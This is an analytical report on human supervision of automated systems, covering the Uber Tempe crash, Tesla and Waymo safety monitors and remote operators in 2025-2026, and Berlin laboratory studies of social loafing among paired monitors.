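|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 | Car stops in time |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 13 mph |
| 1.7 | 0.5 | 30 mph |
| 2.2 or later | 0 | 39 mph, as happened |

The passenger therefore had about 0.9 seconds to see Herzberg and shout if the car was to stop in time. By the NTSB's more cautious figure, she had about 0.2 seconds. Few people could react that quickly, and no one could do it while typing on a laptop.

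This calculation understates the passenger's chances in some respects. A driver might respond faster to a shout than to noticing a figure in the headlights. Even delayed braking could have saved Herzberg's life, since an impact at 13 mph is much less dangerous than one at 39, and a slower car would have given her longer to get out of its way. Nothing blocked the view during the curve, so a passenger looking at the far lanes could have seen her when the radar detected her, 1.7 seconds earlier, and would then have had more than two and a half seconds to speak up. An alert passenger therefore had some chance of preventing the death, but a much smaller one than an alert driver with the same view of the road.

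### Discouraging phone use

Vasquez's account was streaming for the whole 39 minutes on public roads, so a colleague in the passenger seat would have had much longer to notice the phone than to notice Herzberg. Objecting at any point could have changed what happened, even if the colleague never saw Herzberg. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond to her, by the NTSB's estimate, and would probably have avoided the crash or at least lessened its force. Vasquez might also have left the phone alone with someone sitting next to her.

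The direct evidence for this comes from two operators whom Uber fired for using their phones. Adam Caplinger, in Pittsburgh, took a photo at a red light on his first day alone in the car. He reported himself, and managers then showed him a video of him still typing while the car was moving, which he did not remember doing. Flavio Beltran, in Tempe, who had designed the office poster warning operators to leave their phones alone, photographed an airplane's trail. Both men told Wired that they would not have taken the pictures if a second person had still been in the car. They had a reason to blame the company's policy, and taking a photo is a smaller lapse than watching a television show. Still, their claim is plausible, because a second person would have seen the phone immediately and Uber treated its use as grounds for dismissal.

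A second operator can also make the driver less careful, and two people who work together every night may come to tolerate each other's phone use. The Tempe records contain no test of either possibility. Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, but cars had two operators in some of those months and one in others, and there is no separate count for each arrangement. Separate counts would still be hard to interpret, because Uber found only the violations that it looked for or that someone reported.

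The crash record also doesn't show whether cars with one operator crashed more often than cars with two. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's cars were involved in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and in two a passing pedestrian vandalized it. In the other two the test car hit something, once a bent post in a bicycle lane and once a parked car, after the operator swerved to avoid oncoming traffic. The NTSB did not divide the incidents by crew size or report how many miles each kind of crew had driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for either from its report. The rates would also mean little with only two collisions in which the test car hit something.

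On March 13, 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers urging the company to put two people in every car again. He also argued that a much smaller fleet would make an accident significantly less likely. He complained that some drivers seemed poorly trained and that they had damaged a car nearly every other day in February. That rate implies about 14 damaged cars that month, so Miller was evidently counting minor damage that the list of 37 leaves out. His email shows that the risk was foreseeable, but not how much of it came from having one person in the car instead of two.

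The NTSB's conclusion about redundancy is therefore a judgment not based on comparative data. The old arrangement was hardly redundant in the strict sense, because the second person's main duty was to take notes or check a screen. The conclusion holds up better as a claim about the operator's behavior, because Uber removed a witness whose presence can keep a driver off her phone even if the witness doesn't monitor the road well.

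### Supervisors who rarely looked

Uber could also watch its operators on video, because every car had a camera pointed at the driver's seat. The Tempe center employed 16 supervisors for 254 operators. Uber told investigators that managers made random spot checks, but it could not document how often. It acknowledged that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report that someone had broken a rule. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. No colleague had ever reported her, and she had received a bonus for her work in the last quarter of 2017.

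One supervisor told Wired that the company did not watch drivers in real time because it did not want them to feel spied on. Managers mostly trusted operators to police themselves and urged them to report each other. When Uber removed the second operator from its cars, it removed most of the people who could have reported a driver. Beltran noticed an operator in a passing car looking at him as he took his picture, but few rule-breakers would be seen that way, especially at night.

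A supervisor reviewing video cannot stop a crash that is seconds away, but he can correct an operator's habit weeks before it causes one. Three minutes of video like the last three of this trip would have shown him an operator who kept looking down, though not the phone she was looking at. Nobody knows whether Vasquez behaved the same way on earlier drives. Still, checking a short sample from each operator would have cost far less than paying a second operator in every car. The NTSB found that Uber's failure to use the cameras made the loss of the second operator more harmful.

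Uber's management also lacked this separation. Its self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, did that job too, so one person was responsible for both running the tests and judging whether they were safe.

### The new arrangement

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test a week later. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. In July it laid off about 100 operators in Pittsburgh and replaced their job with one called "mission specialist", according to Route Fifty's *Uber Has Terminated Its Self-driving Car Operators In Pittsburgh* (2018).

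When testing resumed in December 2018, nine months after the crash, each car carried two of these specialists. The one behind the wheel now had only to watch the road and take over when necessary. The one in the passenger seat did the tagging and also served as a "redundant monitor" of the road and the software. This is the first clear description of the second seat as a monitoring job.

Uber also installed a new camera system that detected when the driver had looked away from the road for several seconds, sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who examined the video. Such a system could have responded to many of Vasquez's longer glances on the night of the crash. Uber limited driving to four hours per shift, down from ten, and required a break after two hours instead of four and a half. It also moved the safety and training teams from the operations department to a separate safety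 department.

Other changes reduced the need for a good watcher. Uber left Volvo's emergency braking on, because engineers had fixed the radar and braking conflicts that Uber had cited for disabling it. The software no longer delayed braking, and it kept an object's movement history when it reclassified the object. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

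Uber also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph and confined the cars to a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters. The lower speed gives a passenger without a brake much more time to warn the driver. At 25 mph the car can stop in about 23 feet, so from 243 feet away the driver would have about six seconds to start braking instead of 2.6. If she still took 1.7 seconds to respond to a shout, the passenger would have more than four seconds to notice the danger and shout, compared with less than one at the old speed.

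Because Uber made all these changes together, nobody can tell how much the second person contributed. The NTSB said only that the second operator and the new camera system began to address the weaknesses in oversight. Companies that later tested robotaxis made different choices about who should sit in the car and what that person could control.

### Who took the blame

Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the case to neighboring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, because it had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). In a letter of March 4, 2019, Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, announced without giving reasons that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". This decision removed the conflict, so she returned the rest of the case to Maricopa County. She also recommended an expert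 analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, because the video probably did not show the scene accurately.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on September 15, 2020. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, reports that Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. On July 28, 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). The offense was an "undesignated" felony, which the court could reduce to a misdemeanor if she completed probation. Because she pleaded guilty, there was no trial, and no court ruled on how far Uber's decisions excused her.

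The NTSB does not assign legal fault, but it named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because of her phone as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, objects that this ranking contradicts the agency's own analysis. If people are predictably bad at monitoring reliable automation, as the NTSB accepts, then a company that relies on one person to do it has caused the failure at least as much as that person has. The objection is strong when an operator's mind wanders but weaker when she streams a show for the entire drive, although Uber knew that operators were using their phones and had already disciplined 18 of them.

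In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish begins with the Tempe crash and compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples to absorb an impact. A *moral crumple zone* forms when people hold someone responsible for an accident when that person had limited control over the system's behavior. This shifts blame from the technology to the nearest operator. Her main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. At Three Mile Island, early news coverage concentrated on the operators' errors, although the control room had no direct reading of a crucial water level and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters.

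Much of this applies to the Tempe crash. Other people delayed the brakes, disabled Volvo's system, decided that Vasquez should work alone and designed the software that kept losing track of Herzberg. They had at least as much influence on the outcome as she did, and none of them faced charges.

The best reply is the NTSB's finding that an attentive operator would probably have had time to prevent the crash or reduce its force. Vasquez had a steering wheel, a brake and a clear view, so the only limit on her control was that she had to be looking. The law journal article questions whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but she had a few seconds, and she had been looking away for much of the trip. It is hard to call her blameless, but Elish's argument does not require that. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island also made mistakes, and that these made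 the accident worse. She objects that people focus on the operator's mistakes and overlook those who set up the conditions for them.

Her concept would apply more easily to a second person in the passenger seat. If Uber had called that person a monitor in March 2018, the monitor would have been formally responsible for catching what Vasquez missed, but would have had no brake and less than a second to warn Vasquez.

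## Robotaxis with safety monitors and remote operators, 2025-2026

Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, on June 22, 2025, with an employee called a safety monitor in the front passenger seat of each car. Software drove the car, and a remote operator in an office could take control if it got stuck. Tesla's monitor was closer to a dedicated monitor than the note-taking colleague in Uber's test cars, and could also stop the car with a button. Over the next 14 months, Tesla apparently withdrew all its monitors in Austin but kept the remote operators.

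### Where the monitor sat

At the launch, Fortune (2025) reported that it was unclear what influence the monitors had over the car. A passenger's video soon showed that a monitor could stop it. As Futurism described, the robotaxi was pulling over to drop him off and did not react to a UPS truck reversing into the same spot, so the monitor tapped "Stop In Lane" on the touchscreen and the car halted. From that seat, a monitor could also grab the steering wheel but could not reach the pedals.

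On September 1, 2025, Tesla extended the service to highways and put the monitor behind the wheel for those trips. ArenaEV quotes the company's statement that monitors sat there only "for trips that involve highway driving", as a cautious first step. The change makes sense because a car stopped in a highway lane is a hazard, and someone with a wheel and pedals can steer it to the shoulder. Electrek's *Tesla moves 'Robotaxi' safety monitor from passenger to driver's seat* suggested that regulation might better explain the timing. In December, Electrek still described the same division between highway and other trips.

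| Period | Monitor in Tesla's Austin cars |
|---|---|
| June to August 2025 | Front passenger seat |
| September 2025 to January 2026 | Driver's seat on trips with highway driving, otherwise passenger seat |
| Late January to summer 2026 | None in some cars |
| By August 2026 | Apparently none in any car |

The choice of seat also affected the crash statistics. With nobody behind the wheel, the service counted as automated driving instead of driver assistance, so Tesla had to report its crashes under different federal rules, according to ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble*.

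### What the remote operator could do

Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving vehicle companies about their remote staff in February 2026. Tesla replied on March 26 that its remote operators could advise the software, move the car a short distance, unlock its doors or change its destination. As a last resort, the company said, they could take direct control of a car that was stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph.

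These operators worked through a queue of help requests and did not watch the cars between calls. Tesla's software decided which car each operator connected to. The monitor on board was therefore the only person whose job was to watch the car continuously.

Driving from an office also involves a delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car travels about 4.4 feet in that time. Tesla did not tell Markey how long its own lag was, how often its remote staff stepped in, or whether they had contributed to any crashes, though by then they had contributed to at least two.

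### Two crashes under remote driving

The public learned of both crashes in May 2026, when Tesla stopped withholding the narratives in its federal crash reports. In July 2025, a robotaxi with no passengers had stopped on the right side of a street and failed to move forward. The monitor asked for help, and a remote operator took control. The operator gradually sped up, turned left across the street, drove over the curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. The monitor suffered minor injuries, according to Wired's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* (2026).

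In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation, again with no passengers aboard. The remote operator took over while the car was stopped, drove straight ahead and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, scraping the left front fender and tire. Both operators stayed within the 10 mph limit that Tesla later described to Markey, so the limit reduced the force of the crashes but would not have prevented them.

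News reports disagree about where the monitors sat. TechCrunch's *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026) put them behind the wheel, and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* repeated this. Wired put them in the passenger seat. The crash narratives do not mention the seat, but other evidence supports Wired's account. In July 2025 the service did not yet use highways, and monitors rode in the passenger seat. The January crash happened on a city street, where Tesla's policy also put the monitor in the passenger seat. The copy of the federal record in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) lists the driver or operator type for that crash as "None". A monitor with a wheel and pedals would also have had little reason to ask someone else to drive. The monitor was therefore almost certainly in the passenger seat in the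 July crash, and probably in the January one.

In both cases, the roles changed partway through. While the software drove, the monitor watched it. When the July car stopped and would not continue, the monitor noticed the failure and reported it. The remote operator then took over the driving, and the monitor was the only other person who could notice a mistake. Neither the narratives nor Tesla's letter indicates that Tesla had told monitors to supervise remote operators. Someone who has just asked an expert for help may also be slow to overrule that expert, although neither narrative records what the monitor did during the drive.

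Tesla did not say whether the stop button still worked during remote driving. If it did, the July monitor probably had a few seconds to use it. A car accelerating gently from a standstill, at a tenth of the acceleration due to gravity, takes about 3.6 seconds to reach 8 mph. But a left turn around whatever was blocking the car would have looked normal at first, so the monitor had less time than that to recognize the mistake. If the button did not work, the monitor could only shout or grab the wheel. Tesla could have avoided this uncertainty by making the button override both the software and the remote operator, and by telling monitors to use it against either.

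### What the crash reports leave out

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports from every company that runs automated vehicles. Tesla filed 17 for its Austin service between July 2025 and March 2026, all for crashes with a safety monitor aboard. Most describe minor contact, and the average speed was about 6 mph. Two people reported injuries, both of them safety monitors.

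Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, attributes eight of the crashes to other road users, most of whom ran into a stationary Tesla. In seven others, the car hit an object or a dog while the software was driving. Remote operators were driving in the remaining two, although they presumably drove only a tiny share of the miles. This suggests that remote driving is risky, but operators take over only when a car is already in a difficult spot, and two crashes are too few for a reliable rate.

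Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes a third case. In May 2026 an operator trying to get a car out of a dead-end road drove it onto a grassy slope and into a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Electrek points out that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, but crash reports leave out the times an operator freed a car without hitting anything.

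The reports also include crashes that monitors in the car did not prevent. In six of the seven crashes under software control, the car touched a stationary object: a chain across a parking-lot entrance, a trailer hitch, a utility pole, a parked tow truck and, in two crashes, a curb (once after a tire puncture). Sitting in the passenger seat may have made some of these harder for the monitor to catch, since the car hit the pole while backing up and scraped the tow truck with its left mirror.

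NHTSA's data don't record the crashes that monitors prevented. They omit the UPS truck incident and a near-collision with a train that Fortune (2025) reported in July 2025. A Business Insider reporter took five rides that month and saw people intervene three times, once because the car was going the wrong way on a one-way street, according to OECD's *Tesla Robotaxi Test Rides Require Human Intervention After AI Driving Errors* (2025). These accounts show that monitors were useful, but nobody can calculate a catch rate from them.

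Without that rate, the seven crashes under software control are weak evidence of how the cars would have done alone, because a low count could reflect good software or good monitors. If monitors prevented half of the crashes the software would otherwise have caused, there would have been 14 without them. If they prevented nine out of ten, there would have been 70.

The reports do not include mileage either, so crash rates depend on figures from elsewhere. Fortune (2026) cites Electrek's estimate of one crash every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the rate for human drivers. Electrek based it on roughly 800,000 paid miles, but at least nine of the 17 crashes happened with no passenger in the car. If the paid miles exclude driving without passengers, the estimate counts crashes from those trips but not their mileage, and so overstates the rate. The estimate also includes crashes that other drivers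 caused.

Some collisions may be missing from the database. In July 2025 someone filmed a robotaxi touching a parked Toyota Camry. OECD's *Tesla Robotaxi's First Collision Highlights Autonomous Driving Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the incident, but none of the 17 narratives matches it.

NHTSA (2026) analyzed 1,493 crashes of automated vehicles from July 2021 through June 2025 and noted whether each vehicle had a safety driver. Even with this larger sample, finding out which arrangement was safer would require knowing how far the vehicles drove with and without a safety driver, and on what kinds of roads.

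### Waymo's remote assistance

Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, does not let its remote staff drive. When its software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a remote agent, who might confirm what an object is or suggest a path around it. The software keeps driving in the meantime and can reject the advice. In a letter to Markey dated February 17, 2026, Waymo wrote that the software resolves the vast majority of these requests before an agent answers. A specially trained team can move a stranded car off a fast road at 2 mph, but Waymo said it had never used this tool outside training.

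Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. Half worked in the United States and half in the Philippines. Each agent answers one question, usually within seconds, and then returns to a pool to wait for the next. Waymo does not ask agents to watch the cars continuously, which one person could not do for 43 cars.

This largely avoids the problem of people losing focus while waiting for a rare failure, but a human gets involved only if the software detects that it needs help. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car braked but still hit a student at 17 mph or less, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the remote agent got involved afterward, calling 911 and later directing the car to the curb. Waymo acknowledges that remote assistance is not designed to prevent imminent collisions.

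A remote agent can also give the wrong answer. On the morning of January 12, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped in Austin for a school bus that was picking up students with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car's software asked remote assistance whether this was a school bus with active signals, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records the exchange as a preliminary finding. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

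The software acted correctly until it received the agent's answer. In effect, the car stayed stopped only if both the software and the agent called for it. That rule is a poor choice at a school bus, where missing a danger does far more harm than stopping needlessly. The car should have stayed stopped until the bus's stop arms folded in, whatever the agent said.

Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The office also asks whether the agent had a US driver's license. Waymo's agents in the Philippines hold local licenses, but this agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain the mistake.

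### Monitors and investigations in late 2026

Tesla began testing cars with nobody in the front seats in December 2025. The next month it offered the first public rides in Austin without a safety monitor (Awan, 2026, *Tesla starts robotaxi rides without a safety monitor in Austin*). On August 20, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported signs that the whole Austin fleet was running without monitors. The evidence came from Robotaxi Tracker, an independent website whose creator had given The Verge its data for the previous two weeks, according to *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (IT之家, 2026).

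Tesla announced in early September that its cars had driven more than a million miles without a monitor, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). If remote operators still worked only from the help queue, nobody was continuously watching those cars. For part of 2026, cars with and without monitors operated in the same city. Comparing the two groups could be useful, but only if they drove similar routes and Tesla published crashes and miles for each.

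On September 3, Tesla added the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or brake pedal, to the Austin service. A monitor on board could not take over the driving, even from the front left seat. The next day, NHTSA opened an audit to check whether Tesla had properly certified that the car met federal safety standards (Condon, 2026, *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*). The agency was also investigating why Tesla had apparently failed to report crashes promptly, which is another reason to be cautious about the crash counts.

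Waymo's school-bus problem began before the agent's mistake in January. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, and in December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. Its cars continued to pass stopped buses afterward, including one in Austin on March 25, 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, or until around 2027. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). All seven companies he asked had refused to tell him how often those staff intervene.

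## The Berlin experiments: two people monitoring one automated system

Crash reports cannot show how much a second watcher adds, because nobody records the failures that watchers catch. In a laboratory, researchers can assign people at random to watch alone or with a partner and count every check they make. Psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin have done this since 2007, mostly with a simulated chemical plant. In their best-known experiments, two people who shared the monitoring did not do measurably better than one person alone. In other experiments, the group found arrangements in which the second person helped a great deal.

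### Bystanders and shouting students

One of the two older lines of research that led to the Berlin experiments is on diffusion of responsibility. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk to each other over an intercom from separate rooms. One of the voices, which was a recording, then appeared to have a seizure. Of the students who believed that nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. That fell to 62% when students believed one other person was listening, and to 31% when they believed four others were. All of them had heard the seizure, so believing that others were listening affected whether they acted, not whether they noticed. Two monitors who have both seen a machine go wrong could fail in the same way.

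Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins studied effort instead. In 1979 they asked students to shout as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headphones. When students believed that one other person was shouting with them, they shouted at 82% of their solo intensity. When they believed that five others were shouting, they reached 74%. The students were shouting alone in both cases, so poor coordination cannot explain the drop.

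In 1993 Karau and Williams pooled 78 studies of social loafing and found it in many kinds of task, with a moderate average effect. They argued that people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their effort to help achieve something they value. Shepperd (1993), in *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, similarly proposed that people hold back when they see no value in contributing, when their contribution seems to make no difference, or when contributing is too much of a burden.

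When two people monitor a reliable machine, one diligent person can usually check everything, so the other may reasonably conclude that her own checks will change nothing.

### The simulated chemical plant

In the 2016 experiment, Cymek and colleagues tested 36 people, all but one of them students. Each person did three tasks on one screen. They did subtractions to order chemicals, with ten seconds for each, and opened and closed valves in a fixed sequence to change the coolant in two tanks. They also monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber, such as "temperature high", and proposed a response.

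To check a diagnosis, a participant had to click two buttons that revealed the raw readings. If she clicked nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared and another soon took its place. Each click gave her three more seconds. There were 144 diagnoses in about 48 minutes, and the researchers counted a check as full only if she opened both readings. They told everyone that the automation was reliable but not perfect, although it never made a mistake.

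Some participants worked alone. The researchers introduced each of the others to a partner and told them that both would monitor the same automation, but that each would be solely responsible for their own chemicals and coolant. The partners sat side by side, separated by a partition, and were not allowed to talk. Neither would be told about errors the other found, and only their combined score would count.

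People with a partner made 84.56 full checks on average, 25% fewer than the 112.28 made by people working alone. They knew that they shared the responsibility, but they did not report lower motivation or rate their own performance as worse, so asking them how hard they were working would not have revealed the missing checks.

People working alone made slightly more checks as the session went on, while people with partners made slightly fewer. The solo workers did not show the decline that Mackworth found with his clock, perhaps because they were still learning a busy task. Pairs did better than solo workers in the first eight minutes or so, but most of that advantage then disappeared.

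### What the partner was worth

The researchers gave a pair credit for a diagnosis if at least one member had fully checked it. On that count, pairs made 125.00 full checks, about 13 more than one person alone. A pair without loafing should have done better. A solo worker checked 78% of the diagnoses and skipped 22%. If two such people skipped diagnoses independently, both would skip the same one about 4.9% of the time, so together they would check

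144 × (1 − 0.22²) ≈ 137.

| | Full checks, of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 112 | 78% |
| One member of a pair | 85 | 59% |
| Both members of a pair combined | 125 | 87% |
| Two people without loafing (calculated) | 137 | 95% |

A partner should have added about 25 checks but added about 13, so loafing roughly halved the expected gain. By the break-even formula, people who check 78% alone can drop to about 53% in a pair before the pair does no better than one person, and these people dropped only to 59%.

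The loss came from partners checking less, not from shared blind spots. Two people who each checked 85 diagnoses at random would have covered about 119 between them. The pairs covered slightly more than that, so their checks overlapped no more than chance would predict.

The pairs also duplicated much of their work. Each pair made about 169 full checks, 44 of which repeated a check by the other partner. If the partners had split the 144 diagnoses evenly, they could have covered them all with 72 checks each, fewer than they made anyway. Splitting the work would also make it obvious who had skipped a check. But each diagnosis would then depend on one person, and nobody would catch a failure that person misread.

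### How firm the result is

Cymek and colleagues found no significant difference between the 125 checks by pairs and the 112 by people working alone, and concluded that a second person had not made the system more reliable. The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Their test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval for the pairs' advantage of roughly −6 to +31 checks, which includes both zero and the full 25 checks that a pair without loafing would have gained.

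It also appears to have counted each pair twice, once for each member. A test of this kind has two fewer degrees of freedom than scores. The comparison of pairs with solo workers has 34 degrees of freedom, so it used 36 scores, one for every person in the experiment. With one score for each of the nine pairs and 18 solo workers, there would have been 27 scores and 25 degrees of freedom. Double counting makes a sample look larger than it is, so the true uncertainty is wider still.

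The finding that people checked less with a partner is sounder, because each person supplied one score. Its size is also uncertain, since the same calculation gives a range from about 2 to about 53 fewer checks.

The setting limits how far the results apply to real control rooms. The participants were beginners who would never see the plant again, and a missed check harmed nobody. Partners could not talk, so neither could ask the other whether a reading looked odd. Team-only scoring hid each person's contribution, which is a known cause of loafing. Because the automation never failed, the researchers measured how much people checked it, not whether they detected failures. They also did not report performance on the chemical and coolant tasks, so partners may have shifted their effort to the tasks that nobody else was doing. That would be a sensible use of a partner, but it would not make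 the automation safer.

### Promising individual feedback

The 2016 experiment repeated a 2007 finding by Domeinski and colleagues that people who believed they had a crewmate cross-checked the automation less and were more likely to miss its failures. Domeinski and colleagues did not compare whole pairs with single operators, and solo operators in these early studies checked almost everything, which left a pair little room to do better.

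Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, tested a possible remedy for loafing. They divided 46 people into three groups. The first group worked alone, and the second worked with a supposed partner. The third also had a supposed partner, but the researchers told these people that their individual monitoring would be tracked and the results reported back to them. Expecting feedback reduced the loafing. People in the second group checked significantly less than people in the other two groups and missed more of the unexpected failures.

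*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), a paper by Cymek, extended the idea to whole pairs in two experiments. When only the team was scored, people with a partner found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. When people expected individual feedback after the session, they checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, and the pairs then did better than individuals. For a manager, this is the most useful result in the series, because individual feedback keeps the second person in place and changes only whether each person expects someone to look at their own results.

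If two partners miss failures independently, a 25% loss in each person's detection rate cancels the benefit of pairing only when a person working alone catches about 89% of failures. With the loss, each partner catches about 67%, and together they catch 89%. When a person working alone catches less than that, a partner has more left to find, so the pair should catch more despite the loafing. If it does not, the partners are probably missing the same failures, or the sample is too small to show the gain.

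In an earlier study of error checking, *Redundant systems influences on performance* (1997), Conte and Jacobs found that redundancy could make people more or less accountable, depending on how it was set up, and that accountable people checked more accurately and spent longer on the task.

Both Berlin studies tested the expectation of feedback within a single session, so participants had no time to learn that the promised report never came or had no consequences. Uber filmed its operators in Tempe every night, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and one operator streamed a television show while working. A promise of feedback probably needs regular follow-up to keep working over months.

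### Checks made one after the other

In the plant experiments, both people monitored at the same time. In many workplaces, people check one after the other, and the results there are more encouraging.

Cymek reviews several such experiments. In one, people proofread a document that someone else had already reviewed. They spent less time on it and missed more errors when the first reviewer was highly reliable, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable. In another, participants searched ultrasound images of a copper part for cracks and pores. The researchers told some of them that a highly experienced colleague had gone first. That colleague found only 66% of the flaws, and the participants' own detection did not get worse. They evidently responded to the quality of the work they could see rather than to the colleague's reputation.

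Cymek and Manzey studied this question in the chemical plant setting in 2022. In one experiment, the second person could not see the first person's verdicts, and neither loafed. In the other, the second person could see them, and the first person was almost always right. First checkers kept up their effort, but second checkers did much less checking over time and missed more of the remaining defects. They also did not put the saved effort into their other task, which weakens the charitable reading of the 2016 result. Even so, pairs in both experiments checked more products and found more defects than people working alone.

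Cymek then removed the competing tasks in a 2024 study. Participants searched blurred images for the letter E among similar-looking Fs, using the mouse to uncover a small patch at a time. The 320 images contained 36 targets. In the first experiment, 20 people worked alone and 40 worked as first or second inspectors who could not see each other's marks. Cymek had predicted loafing in both positions but found none. The inspectors covered as much of each image as the solo workers did, spent as long on it and found at least as many targets.

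| Blinded inspection | Targets found, of 9 per block |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 3.6 |
| First inspector | 4.5 |
| Second inspector | 4.1 |
| Both inspectors combined | 6.4 |

The pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for a person alone. Cymek notes that this is slightly better than the 65% expected from two independent solo workers. But the paired inspectors were individually a little better than the solo workers, and the formula for independent watchers predicts about 73% from their own rates, almost exactly what the pairs achieved. The pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 per session instead of 1.6. In this study, each pair contributed only one score to the comparison.

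In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw the first inspectors' marks. They searched for significantly less time, found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. The pairs still detected more than people working alone.

The experiments do not establish why the blinded inspectors did not loaf when the partners in the 2016 experiment did. Those partners could not see each other's checks either, and the researchers told both groups that only the team result counted. The difficulty of the task may matter. Someone who finds 40% of the targets can tell that a second search is worthwhile, whereas two button clicks are enough to check a diagnosis completely. But difficulty does not explain why the blinded checkers in the chemical plant did not loaf in the 2022 experiment. Working in sequence may help, perhaps because each person completes her own inspection, but none of these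 experiments directly compared the two ways of working.

Hiding the first person's answer is an easy precaution for a manager who wants a second opinion. It makes the check somewhat less efficient, because a second inspector who can see the marks can quickly remove the wrong ones.

### Inspecting after a robot

The first checker can also be a machine. In the 2023 study, Cymek and colleagues had 42 students look for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults in pictures of circuit boards. About half of them worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm called Panda had supposedly already inspected and marked. They had watched the robot at work and could hear it moving behind a partition. In fact, the researchers had prepared the marks, which identified every defect in the first three quarters of the session and missed five in the last quarter.

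People working alone found 4.23 of those five defects on average, while people working after the robot found 3.30. Yet both groups uncovered about the same share of each board and spent about the same time on it, and both said they had tried hard and felt responsible. The researchers suspect that people in the robot group moved the mouse over the boards as before but thought less about what it revealed.

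This result complicates the advice about feedback, because a report on how many boards each person had inspected, or how long she had taken, would have shown nothing wrong. Individual feedback on checks could even encourage people to click through the readings without thinking. The manager has to measure how well people detect failures, either by planting failures or by finding out later what people missed.

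People still caught more defects with the robot than without it. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and people found an average of 3.3 of the other five, for a total of about 94. A person working alone found about 80% of all defects, or 77. But if people had searched as well after the robot as they did alone, fewer than one defect would have escaped on average, instead of 1.7. When the first checker is this good, a worse search by the second hardly changes the total caught, but it doubles the number missed.

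The evidence for the difference is modest. It rests on five defects per person and passes the usual threshold for significance only on a one-sided test. The researchers had predicted the direction in advance, which is a fair reason to use one. In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis in 2020, people worked alone, with a human partner or with a robot to fill gift bags with cotton balls. Their output did not differ between the three conditions, although they tended to report less effort with the robot.

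### Replications and field tests

Several Berlin experiments with the same simulated plant have found the loafing effect, which supports the effect but provides little evidence about other workplaces. Other researchers have mostly asked the broader question of whether two people find more errors than one. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, searched for studies of this question outside healthcare. They found nine: two on aviation, three on chemical manufacturing tasks, and four psychology studies of proofreading and visual search. Two people were no better than one at detecting errors in any of these studies.

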